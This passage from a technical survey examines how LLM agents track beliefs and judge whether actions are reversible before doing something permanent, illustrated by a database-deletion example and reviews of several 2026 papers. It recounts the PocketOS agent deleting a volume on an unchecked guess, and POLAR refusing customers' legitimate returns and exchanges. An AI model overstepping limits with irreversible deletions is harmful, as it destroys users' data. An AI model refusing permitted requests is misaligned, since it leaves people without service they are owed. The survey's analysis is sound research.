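3. After the result, the belief had moved slightly towards the truth but was still wrong on average.

So in these cases the agents formed an expectation when they acted, and the result did not change it. When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the environment to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks. This suggests that the agents could have acted well if their beliefs had been correct. But the description may also have contained facts the agents had not yet seen, which would account for part of the improvement.

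As far as the published record shows, the PocketOS agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and did not look for evidence, which is a different failure from belief inertia. An agent with belief inertia might have run the lookup, read "production" in the output, and deleted the volume anyway. Requiring a check before a deletion would help with the PocketOS error but might not help with inertia.

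Wang and colleagues propose a method called Estimate-Verify-Update. At each step the agent writes what it expects its last action to have done, compares this with the actual observation, and rewrites a short description of the environment's state. This resembles the prediction and correction steps of a Bayesian update, but without probabilities. The method raised success rates by about 3 percentage points on average when applied only through the prompt of a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by about 10 points when small models were trained to follow it. Asking DeepSeek V3.2 to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens and gave a lower success rate on ALFWorld, 46.3% against 49.8%, so the gain did not come just from writing more. The method also used fewer tokens per task than ReAct on a 3-billion-parameter model, about 893 instead of 1,213, because the short description replaced the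 history.

One weakness of the method is that the paper's formulas include the new observation in the model's input from the start, so the model can base its "expectation" on the outcome. A developer could avoid this by asking for the prediction before the program carries out the action. If the action is irreversible, this also lets a person or a program read the prediction while there is still time to stop.

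Not all models show belief inertia. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) follows reasoning models as they search for the best combination of experimental settings, and estimates their beliefs from both their written reasoning and the experiments they propose. If a model updates correctly, its beliefs move on average only as much as its uncertainty shrinks, and its current belief does not predict the direction of the next change. Too little movement would indicate entrenchment. The models' beliefs moved most when the first data arrived, and later updates were better calibrated. The results ruled out entrenchment.

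The two findings are compatible. Each step in the biochemical task is meant to produce new data, whereas the knife is one detail in a routine message about a room. Wang and colleagues also chose cases in which an agent had already ignored something, so their 100 cases help explain the error but do not show how often it happens. A result that appears as one line in a long command output is probably more like the knife than the biochemical data.

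### Summaries and selected records

A free-text summary keeps the input short. After each step, or whenever the history gets too long, a language model rewrites the summary to include what has happened. Each rewrite requires the model to generate extra text, and whatever it leaves out is lost unless the developer keeps the full record elsewhere. After ten rewrites, the summary may also no longer show that "it points to the stale copy" was inferred from a single check.

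An alternative is to keep selected parts of the record word for word, as the agent in *PABU* (Progress-Aware Belief Update; Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does. It keeps the user's request, a phrase describing the current stage of the task, the actions it has tried during that stage, the actions now available, the latest observation, and any earlier observations it has chosen to save. At every step, the agent uses a single call to the language model to decide whether to save the last observation, name the current stage, and pick an action. Jiang and colleagues call what the agent keeps a belief state but add that it is "not a probabilistic estimate", and nothing in it represents how likely a hidden fact is.

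The researchers trained the model on records of successful runs. A language model first marked the actions each run needed to succeed, and the researchers tested these marks in the environment. The language model also described the stages of each run and marked the observations that later actions would need. Where a run had taken a detour, the researchers used the next necessary action as the training target.

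On AgentGym, a collection of eight text environments, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system trained on the same runs. The difference is 15.6 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative improvement of 23.9%. PABU did much better than that system on science experiments, at 85.5% against 42.0%, but worse on the two environments where agents look up weather and film information.

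An ablation on ALFWorld separates the effect of the memory from that of the training:

| Training actions | What the model reads | Success | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full history | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
| Only those that made progress | Full history | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Detours replaced | Full history | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
| Detours replaced | PABU's selected record | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

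Better training actions account for 36 of the 41.5 points gained, and the selected record accounts for the other 5.5. The record's clearest benefit is that it halves the input, although the model writes about 70% more output.

Learning from successful runs may be risky when an action is permanent. The training labels mark an observation for saving if a later action in a successful run needed it. Suppose the connection led to the copy in every successful clean-up job. No later action would have needed the server's name, so the model might learn to discard it, even when the name ends in "prod" and the connection does not lead to the copy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that PABU may adapt poorly to rare failures and unfamiliar observations because it does not explore during training.

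### Claims with certainty labels

A list of claims can preserve some doubt without requiring a list of possible states. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) developed the most detailed version of this idea. Its agent consists of two language models that start as copies of the same small model. The belief model reads the goal, the previous list of claims and the new observation, and writes a new list. The policy model reads the goal, the new list and the observation, and picks an action. Neither receives the full history, so the input stays about the same length however long the task lasts, but each step takes two model calls.

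Every claim carries one of seven labels, which the prompt defines roughly like this:

| Label | When the belief model should use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Observed directly this turn |
| Almost certain | Observed earlier, with nothing against it since |
| Probable | Inferred from the goal or a strong pattern |
| Possible | Not yet visited, but with some reason to think so |
| Unlikely | Nearby places visited, with no sign of it |
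| Doubtful | Some evidence against it |
| Unknown | No evidence |

The list must cover the agent's location, the known exits, the relevant objects, what the agent is carrying, and its progress. The belief model must not write plans into it.

Singh and colleagues first trained the belief model on examples from a larger model, GPT-5.4 mini, mainly to teach it the format. They then trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The policy model received 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. The belief model's reward for each list was

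format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success).

- Format sets the whole reward to zero if the list breaks the required structure.
- Tracking is the share of new facts that the belief model added correctly, multiplied by the share of claims that are not out of date. A list with three of four new facts and one outdated claim in ten scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.
- Correctness is the share of claims that are true, with half credit for a true claim that has the wrong label.
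- Diversity is higher when the labels are spread evenly over the scale.
- Success is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if not, discounted by how many steps have passed.

A third, larger language model judged tracking and correctness. Diversity works partly against calibration, because an agent that has correctly confirmed nearly everything scores lower than one that spreads its labels out.

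Singh and colleagues tested the agent on TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games. All the trained agents practised only on Quest, which involves finding and using objects in several rooms. The researchers then tested them on 200 new Quest games, 200 treasure hunts in mazes and 200 cooking tasks. The percentages of games completed were:

| Base model and method | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
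|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 4.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 3B, simpler reinforcement learning | 56.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| 3B, PABU | 73.0 | 72.5 | 33.0 | 59.5 |
| 3B, Agent-BRACE | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
| 4B, untrained | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| 4B, simpler reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| 4B, PABU | 82.2 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 62.7 |
| 4B, Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

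The 3B and 4B models have about 3 and 4 billion parameters, and simpler reinforcement learning means training a single model to choose actions from the full history. Agent-BRACE had the highest average with both base models. But on Cooking, the 4B version did no better than the untrained model and worse than simpler reinforcement learning. Three repeated runs gave nearly the same gap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When Singh and colleagues removed the two rewards that depended on the judge, success rose to 82.0% on Cooking but fell to 72.0% on Quest and Treasure. Those rewards may therefore have made the belief model overfit to the kind of game it was trained on.

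Limiting the labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered average success from 79.3% to 65.3% for the 4B model and from 72.8% to 68.3% for the 3B model. Replacing the labelled claims with a plain summary lowered it much further, to 45.3% and 39.4%. This exaggerates the harm done by summaries, because the summariser was kept fixed rather than trained together with the policy. With labelled claims and a belief model that was also fixed, success was 56.7% and 51.3%, so only about a third of the drop comes from replacing the labelled claims with a summary. The rest comes from losing the joint training.

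To check whether the labels are calibrated, Singh and colleagues gave each one a probability, from 1 for "confirmed" through 0.5 for "possible" to 0 for "unknown", and calculated the Brier score. This is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14, while the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%. A score of 0.28 is still worse than the 0.25 that an agent would get by always answering 50%, although the paper describes the score as well below 0.25.

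The scoring explains some of this. "Unknown" means there is no evidence, but the score counts it as a statement that the claim is false. Early on, 68% of the "unknown" claims were true, and each received the worst possible score. The labels at the top of the scale did better, since at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and at least 91% of "almost certain" claims were true. The same model judged which claims were true and supplied the training reward, so these figures are not an independent test.

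Singh and colleagues argue that underconfidence is the safer error, since a hesitant agent keeps looking. But the database agent needs to be more than 99% sure before deleting. If it deleted whenever the copy was labelled "confirmed", and that label was right 95% of the time, each deletion would have an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. A seven-point scale is precise enough to decide which room to search next, but it doesn't have separate labels for 95% and 99.5%.

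### Probabilities computed outside the language model

A separate program can keep exact probabilities. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for household and grid games. For each hidden object in ALFWorld, the program starts by giving every possible location the same probability. When the agent searches a location without finding the object, the program sets that location's probability to zero and rescales the others. With ten cupboards, one failed search raises each of the other nine from 10% to about 11%. The language model can query the program for an object's location and receive a ranked list of places.

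Kumar and colleagues report that access to these beliefs improved performance. They argue that an agent should be able to ask about the present state directly instead of only simulating what its actions would do, because a few simulations can miss an unlikely danger. In the database example, if the agent simulated five deletions from its initial 90/10 belief, all five would hit the copy 59% of the time. However, their arrangement depends on the model deciding to ask, and they cite work by Qian and colleagues in which agents often failed to use even a perfect simulator when it would have helped.

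Chattopadhayay and Halder remove that choice. Their Belief-State Engine performs the full Bayesian update after every action and inserts the new probabilities into the prompt. The language model sees the current probabilities and a fixed task description, but none of the past actions or observations, so two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt. They prove that the combined agent's actions depend only on the belief, not on how the history is worded, but they do not prove that the language model picks good actions.

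They tested the engine on the Tiger problem, a standard two-state test. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and each door is equally likely to hide it. Listening costs 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door is worth +10, and opening the tiger's door is worth −100. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

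If a second reading agrees, the probability that the door is safe rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. Opening is then worth

0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = +6.7.

If the second reading differs from the first, the belief returns to 50%. An agent should therefore not open a door after one reading, even though it would be right 85% of the time.

With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the agent with the engine chose the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes (95%). Chattopadhayay and Halder compared it with an agent that saw only the latest observation and another that kept a free-text summary of its belief. Both succeeded in 32 of 40 episodes (80%), so the written summary did not increase the number of successes. Both also opened a door after the first reading in every episode, while the agent with the engine listened 1.45 more times on average. Seeing the belief as numbers,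 such as 0.85 and 0.15, apparently helped the agent choose the safe door more often.

The evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract lists six baselines, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only the two just described. The results section gives the number as three because it includes the engine itself. The abstract also lists ten ablations and a repetition with an openly available model. They ran only three of the ablations and did not run the repetition, because calls to the model were too expensive. When they ran the standard engine again for 25 episodes as part of the ablations, it succeeded in 84%. In the main test, its average return was 3.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.41 to 8.24. This interval includes zero, although they write that it does not.

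A larger test found no clear difference in return between the methods. The task was to break into a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or not, which gives 64 possible states. The average return was −5.40 without a belief, −2.80 with the engine and +7.87 with the free-text summary, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. When different histories implied the same belief, the agent was more consistent with the engine than with the summary, but this comparison used only 24 pairs of histories.

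The method can also fail if the instruction that tells the model how to use the probabilities is faulty. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. This happens to work in the Tiger problem, where, after one reading, listening has a higher expected reward (−1) than opening a door (−6.5). In the database example, an agent following the same rule would never run the check, because doing nothing is worth 0 and checking is worth −1. It would leave the copy where it is even though its probabilities were correct.

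An exact update takes much more computation as the number of hidden facts grows. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states, and a full table of transitions between them has about a trillion entries. Programs can approximate the belief with weighted samples, but the samples may miss unlikely states. If a program represented the 0.61% chance of production with 100 random samples, more than half the time none of them would be production, and the agent would estimate the risk as zero.

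Precise arithmetic can also make bad assumptions look reliable. Suppose the agent repeats the check a minute later and again sees "no recent writes". Treating this as independent evidence multiplies the odds against production by another 18, and the probability of production falls to 0.03%. But if the connection does lead to production, both checks fell in the same quiet hour, so the second adds almost nothing and the probability should stay close to 0.61%. The model needs separate states for "production, quiet hour" and "production, busy hour" to capture this. A person reading the history would probably notice that the checks were a minute apart, but an engine without those states would not account for it.

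### Whether to hide the history

Chattopadhayay and Halder's proof requires that the language model never see the raw history. This loses nothing if the engine's model of the task is complete, because the belief then contains everything relevant to the decision. But the history may contain the only evidence that the engine's model is incomplete.

In the earlier contract archive example, an engine that recognises only "recent writes" and "no recent writes" could not use the unfamiliar table names, whereas a language model that read them might stop. But letting the model read such details also brings back the sensitivity to wording and order that the engine is meant to remove. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned an ablation in which the model would see the last five steps as well as the belief, but they did not run it, so there is no direct evidence of which risk is greater.

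For a single irreversible decision, a reasonable compromise is to let a program compute the probability and let the language model read the original outputs only to raise objections. The model could then stop the deletion or ask for another check, but it could not lower the 0.61% to zero.

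## Finding out which actions can be undone

Deleting the production database loses the full 1,000 only if the deletion is permanent. If restoring the database kept the total loss to 50, deleting at once would be worth +4 instead of −91. The agent therefore has to estimate whether it could undo the deletion, as well as which database it is connected to. Developers can record which actions can be undone for each tool, have a program search for actions that reverse a given action, or train an agent to estimate reversibility from experience. None of these methods is fully reliable, largely because whether an action can be undone often depends on facts the agent cannot see.

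### Restoring, compensating and exposure

People use "undo" to mean several different things. Restoring a file from a saved copy returns it to its earlier state. Refunding a charge leaves both the charge and the repayment on the record. Deleting a public post removes it from the page, but the people who read it still know what it said. Finding out whether an action can be undone therefore involves three separate questions: whether the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, whether it can compensate for the effects, and whether anyone else has already seen the change or acted on it.

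Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

- Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can meet one requirement for being undone and fail another. An audit log may contain every deleted row, but the agent can't restore them if it has no permission to insert rows. If an agent sets a price to zero by mistake, a backup can restore the price but not cancel the orders customers placed in the meantime.

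### Five reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes. The examples below come from their registry, which lists tools with the class of each and the reason for it. Git stores successive versions of a project, and SQLite is a small database program.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Viewing the changes prepared for the next Git version | Act |
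| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Saving a new version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Creating a table in SQLite | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
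| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Changing rows in SQLite with a write query | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R3 and R4 actions are both irreversible for an agent that plans on its own. The distinction matters more to the agent's user, who may still be able to get the data back.

If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. The class can also depend on the arguments. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something, so Waghmare and Sufi do not assume a query is harmless because it begins with SELECT. Their classifier applies fixed rules without using a language model, and it assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognise.

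### How reliable the labels are

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. It labels 333 tools R0, meaning they change nothing, and 115 tools R4, the most serious class. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore R4.

MCP has its own hints, which a tool's maker can use to mark the tool as read-only, as destructive, or as dealing with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes and could compare the results with the registry's labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The translated hint was more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33. Ten tools that the registry labels irreversible carried a read-only hint, which could lead an agent to use them freely. MCP's hints also cannot express compensation,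 so every comparable R2 tool received a different class.

These figures do not show which label is right. The registry is a draft that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked with AI assistance, and their review of it is weak evidence of its accuracy. The reviewer, Sufi, rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, or 51%. Waghmare and Sufi say that this was not an independent review, and they do not present the match rate as an estimate of accuracy.

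The review kept 30 of the 34 R4 labels it examined but only one of the 31 R1 labels, and it moved the other 30 to a more serious class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change or who would have to carry out the recovery. Wrong R1 labels do the most harm because R1 is the class that allows an agent to change something without asking first.

The classes did not reduce the number of interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi applied them to recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how often an agent would have had to ask for approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent would have asked 1,904 times under a policy based on the classes and 1,895 times under a simpler rule that required approval before every write.

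### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out recoveries on small test files and databases. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and a program then tried to remove the agent's edit. It used three methods, and all four test files gave the same results:

| What the colleague did | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
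|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

Restoring the saved copy met the literal definition of undoing, since it returned the file to exactly how it was before the agent touched it, but it also destroyed the colleague's work. Similarly, in SQLite, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but erased the row. An agent that checks its recovery only by comparing the result with the earlier state would report success in both cases.

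Other recoveries failed because the documented method did not suit the situation. Git's command for undoing the latest commit worked in ordinary cases. During a merge, it restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was under way. When a colleague had made a newer commit, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, and it did not recover text from a formatted editor in any of the three.

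These cases show that a single label for a tool can be wrong. For example, whether an agent can undo a Git version depends on whether a merge is in progress and whether anyone has saved another version since. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims, so the results do not measure how often recovery fails in practice.

### What counts as compensation

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, correspond to R0. Irreversible actions include deleting unique data without a backup. The scheme has no equivalent of R3, so it does not distinguish between data that only a provider's staff could recover and data that nobody could.

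They describe "idempotent" actions as those that leave the world unchanged, but their formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a database satisfies that formula, so a program that classified tools by checking whether repetition made any difference would put a permanent deletion in the safest class.

The schemes also differ on how to classify messages. Zhai and colleagues call an email compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4. The better classification depends on the message's content. A correction largely repairs a wrong meeting time, but it does nothing for a patient whose medical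 records went to a stranger. Assigning one class to the email tool would treat both cases the same.

Zhai and colleagues' central claim is that an agent's flexibility is limited by the reversibility of its past actions. If the user changes the request after the agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new one, no planner can satisfy the new request in full. This follows from the definitions. They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and state that a run of n steps contains on average at least (1 − ratio) × n actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. That holds only if the agent uses the remaining tools at least as often as their share of the list suggests. If an agent has one payment tool and three reversible tools, the formula gives at least 25 such actions in 100 steps, but the agent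 might make only one payment.

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 worked on simulated jobs such as planning an event, and the user changed the request just after the agent first took an action it could not simply reverse. One method went back to the earliest action that conflicted with the new request, compensated for it, and continued from there. Another compensated for all the actions and started again. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The first method averaged 3.07 and the second 3.17, with no clear difference between them. However, the first discarded only 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for the second. Continuing without undoing anything scored 2.78.

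The tools in this experiment had labels giving their class, so the results indicate how much work an agent can save when it knows which actions it can undo, but not whether it could find that out by itself.

### Searching for a way back

A program can also search for the actions that would undo a given action. For classical planning, *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines an action as reversible if there is some way to undo all its effects, and as uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes them whatever the earlier state was.

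The difference between reversible and uniformly reversible actions matters for an agent with partial information. Flipping a switch is uniformly reversible, because flipping it again always restores its earlier state. Setting a switch to "on" is reversible, but not uniformly. The agent must turn the switch off again if it was off before, and leave it alone if it was already on. An agent that did not check the switch beforehand does not know how to undo the action.

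*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) checks whether an agent can undo an action no matter which state it took the action in. Checking the states one by one would take too long, so the paper turns the question into a contingent planning problem, in which the starting state is uncertain and the plan may branch on what the agent observes. The method can also find actions that the agent can undo only from some states, or check whether the agent can always get back to a state at least as good. It was often effective on standard planning benchmarks and in a cloud management application.

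Cost and chance complicate the answer. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, distinguish weak reversal, where some path back exists, from strong reversal, where a policy is guaranteed to get back eventually. They illustrate this with a shopping agent. Every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. After placing an order, the agent wants to get back to having the item in its cart:

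- If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and adds it to the cart, at a cost of 3.
- If the order has shipped, the agent returns it, searches and adds the item, at a cost of 12.

These are the lowest possible costs. The item may become unavailable whenever the agent tries to add it, and then the agent has to search again. It will succeed eventually if every possible outcome keeps occurring, but the number of attempts has no upper limit, so the worst-case cost has none either. Adding an item to the cart in the first place is much safer, because the agent can always undo it at a cost of 1. Canonaco and colleagues suggest agents may need human approval for actions whose worst-case cost of undoing has no acceptable limit. They assume the agent can see the whole state, including whether the order has shipped.

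Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply the search for reversing actions to language-model agents. Someone who knows the system writes down how the effects of each tool can be reversed, using five relations:

| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Two tools that undo each other's change to one field | w |
| Reversible under a condition | Changing the baggage on a flight reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
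| Compensable | Changing flights and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| Uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| Affects the outside world | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the author's confidence in the entry, and the loss is a number the author sets in advance. With w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, a compensable action scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Before each call that would change something, the program works backwards through the proposed actions and looks for a complete sequence that would reverse them. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the program finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it refuses the call.

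The score combines the chance that a reversal will fail with how much it leaves unrestored. An exact inverse in which the author has 85% confidence scores 0.85, and so does a compensation that always works but loses 15%, although only the first could leave the agent with no way back. A sequence also gets the score of its weakest step, which ignores how risks add up. Ten steps that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together, but if each had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole sequence would work only about 35% of the time. POLAR checks its sequence against the current state without simulating the action or its reversal, so the sequence is only a proposal.

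Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Average task reward rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. The clearest gains were on airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models got worse on those tasks. On retail tasks, five of the six got worse, one of them by 0.24.

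The airline gains may well have come from refusing often rather than from finding out which actions were reversible. Using one of the models that had improved, Kang and colleagues ran a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contained none, so this version refused almost every call that would have changed anything. Its reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests, though each version had its own baseline run and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that frequent refusal may explain the gain, and add that reward does not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

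The retail losses point to a different problem. The calls POLAR refused most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately request. These calls are hard to reverse, but that is no reason to refuse a customer who wants one. Reversibility affects how much harm a mistake would do, but the agent must also estimate how likely a mistake is.

### Measures learned from experience

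Kang and colleagues trace graded measures of reversibility partly to reinforcement learning, where an agent can estimate them by practising. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to return the agent to its starting point. The agent stopped before entering any state from which that policy was unlikely to succeed. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which of two observations came first. If one almost always comes before the other, the step between them is probably hard to reverse.

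Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. It penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. For each possible state x, the measure compares how easily the agent could reach x after doing nothing, R₀(x), with how easily it can reach x now, R(x). The penalty is the average over all states of

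max(0, R₀(x) − R(x)).

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids the error in the file experiment. The colleague's new paragraph would still exist, so a recovery that erases it counts as damage. Comparing with the state before the agent's edit would count that recovery as perfect.

An agent cannot practise permanent deletions on a live database. It can learn from records of other people's actions instead, but in those records an action that people rarely reverse looks much like one that nobody can reverse.

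### When reversibility is hidden

Whether an agent can undo a deletion usually depends on whether a working backup exists. The agent may not be able to see whether one exists, so this belongs in its belief state along with the location of the connection. The same applies to other conditions for undoing an action, such as whether the agent still has permission to write, or whether a recipient has opened a message the agent wants to withdraw.

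In the database example, suppose that restoring production from a backup would still leave a total loss of 50, and that q is the probability that the backup works. Deleting at once is then worth

9 − 0.1 × [50q + 1,000(1 − q)].

If q is 0.8, this comes to −15. It is positive only if q is above about 0.96, so a backup that probably works is not enough to justify deleting when the agent has a 10% chance of being connected to production. After one reassuring check, that chance is 0.6%. With q still at 0.8, deleting is then worth about +8.5, compared with +3.8 if there were no backup.

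The agent can update q as it updates any other belief. Suppose the provider's control panel shows "backup completed" 99% of the time for a working backup and 60% of the time for a faulty one, perhaps one that is incomplete. Seeing that message raises q from 0.8 to only 0.87, and deleting at once would still lose about 8.5 on average. Suppose instead that someone tests the backup by restoring it to a separate server, and that a working backup passes this test 99% of the time and a faulty one 2%. A pass raises q to 0.995, and deleting is then worth about +3.5 on average, before subtracting anything for the test itself.

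Neither observation helps if the deletion also removes the backup, which can happen when the data and the backup are stored in the same place. The transition probabilities for "delete" therefore have to cover both. Waghmare and Sufi's rules deal with part of this problem. A developer can lower an action's class to R1 by promising to save the earlier state first. The lower class applies only once the program has confirmed that the copy exists, though the program cannot confirm that the copy is complete.

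Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, treat the outcome of the reversing action as uncertain too. Suppose an agent tries to refund a mistaken charge and the request times out. The refund may have failed, may have gone through, or may still be in progress. Even if the agent checks the account and finds no refund, the first request could still take effect, and a second attempt might then refund the customer twice.

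Their program keeps a list of possible states and removes those that conflict with what the agent observes. Each state specifies whether each action and each compensation will succeed and how long it will take. The program rules out any action that would break a safety condition in even one remaining state, however unlikely. If a rule like this forbade any unrecoverable loss, the database agent could not delete at q = 0.995, even though deleting has a positive expected value. The developer has to supply the list of states and specify which actions have a reversal, so the program never uses a successful deletion as evidence that a reversal exists.

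The agent may be unable to see whether its recovery has worked. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer through its screen. The screen can look exactly as it did before a mistake while a hidden configuration file is still altered, so a test that compares only screenshots will sometimes report a recovery that has not happened. The paper therefore requires both the visible and the hidden state to match what they were before the mistake.

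Deleting one thing can also change whether the agent can undo something else. The stale copy in the example might be the only usable backup of production, in which case +10 overstates the value of deleting it. Nobody would notice the loss until they needed to restore production, perhaps months after the agent reported the task complete.

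## Deciding whether to look, ask or act

Running a read-only check, testing a backup and asking a database's owner take time or attention, and none completes the task. An agent needs such steps because it will sometimes destroy the wrong thing without them, but it will never finish if it always takes another. It can choose between looking and acting by using a measure from decision theory called the value of information.

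### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected value of the best action after the answer arrives, minus the value of the best action now. Subtracting the cost of asking gives the net value:

net value = Σ_y p(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

Here b is the agent's current belief, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action under that belief. The sum runs over the possible answers y, b_y is the belief after answer y, and c is the cost of asking. The agent should ask if the net value is positive.

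In the database example, V(b) is 0 at the start because doing nothing is better than deleting. The check shows "no recent writes" with probability 0.815, and deleting is then worth about 3.8. It shows "recent writes" with probability 0.185, and the agent then does nothing. The check is therefore worth 0.815 × 3.8 ≈ 3.1, or 2.1 after subtracting the penalty of 1 for running it.

If the agent runs another check whose errors are independent of the first, the same calculation gives:

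| Results so far | Probability of the copy | Best action now | Value of one more check, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | Do nothing, 0 | 3.1 |
| One "no recent writes" | 0.994 | Delete, +3.8 | 4.8 |
| Two "no recent writes" | 0.9997 | Delete, +9.7 | 0 |
| One "recent writes" | 0.486 | Do nothing, 0 | 0 |

The second check is worth more than the first, even though the agent is already 99.4% sure that it won't hit production. Without a second check, the agent would delete, and the remaining 0.6% chance of hitting production carries an expected loss of 6.1. The check would catch 95% of those cases, which avoids 5.8 of that loss. It would also stop 10% of the correct deletions, which loses 1.0, so the net gain is 4.8. After two reassuring results, a third check is worth nothing because the agent would delete whatever the result.

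An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore undervalues the first check, expecting a net gain of only 2.1. A plan to run a second check whenever the first is reassuring, and to delete only if both are, is worth 7.04 before accounting for the checks themselves. Subtracting 1 for the first check and an average of 0.815 for the second, which the agent doesn't always run, leaves 5.2. Allowing a third check when the first two disagree raises this to about 5.9.

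The error can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent is only 80% sure of the copy at first. Deletion would still have a negative expected value after one reassuring check, so a single check is worth nothing and an agent that plans only one step ahead gives up. But a plan of up to two checks is worth 4.3 after costs.

An agent that knew for certain where its connection led would gain 9 on average, so no question is worth more than that. If the database's owner always knows the answer and interrupting her loses 5, asking her is worth 4. That is better than one check, which is worth 2.1, but worse than up to two independent checks, which are worth 5.2.

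The chance of undoing a mistake can make a perfect answer less valuable and a single check more valuable. If a backup limits the total loss from deleting production to 50, deleting at once is worth +4 and a perfect answer adds only 5. A single check now adds 3.9 instead of 3.1, because one reassuring result leaves a risk low enough for the agent to accept. A second check would then add nothing.

### Repeating a check

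All the figures for a second check assume that its errors are independent of the first check's. That assumption fails when both checks are made in the same quiet hour.

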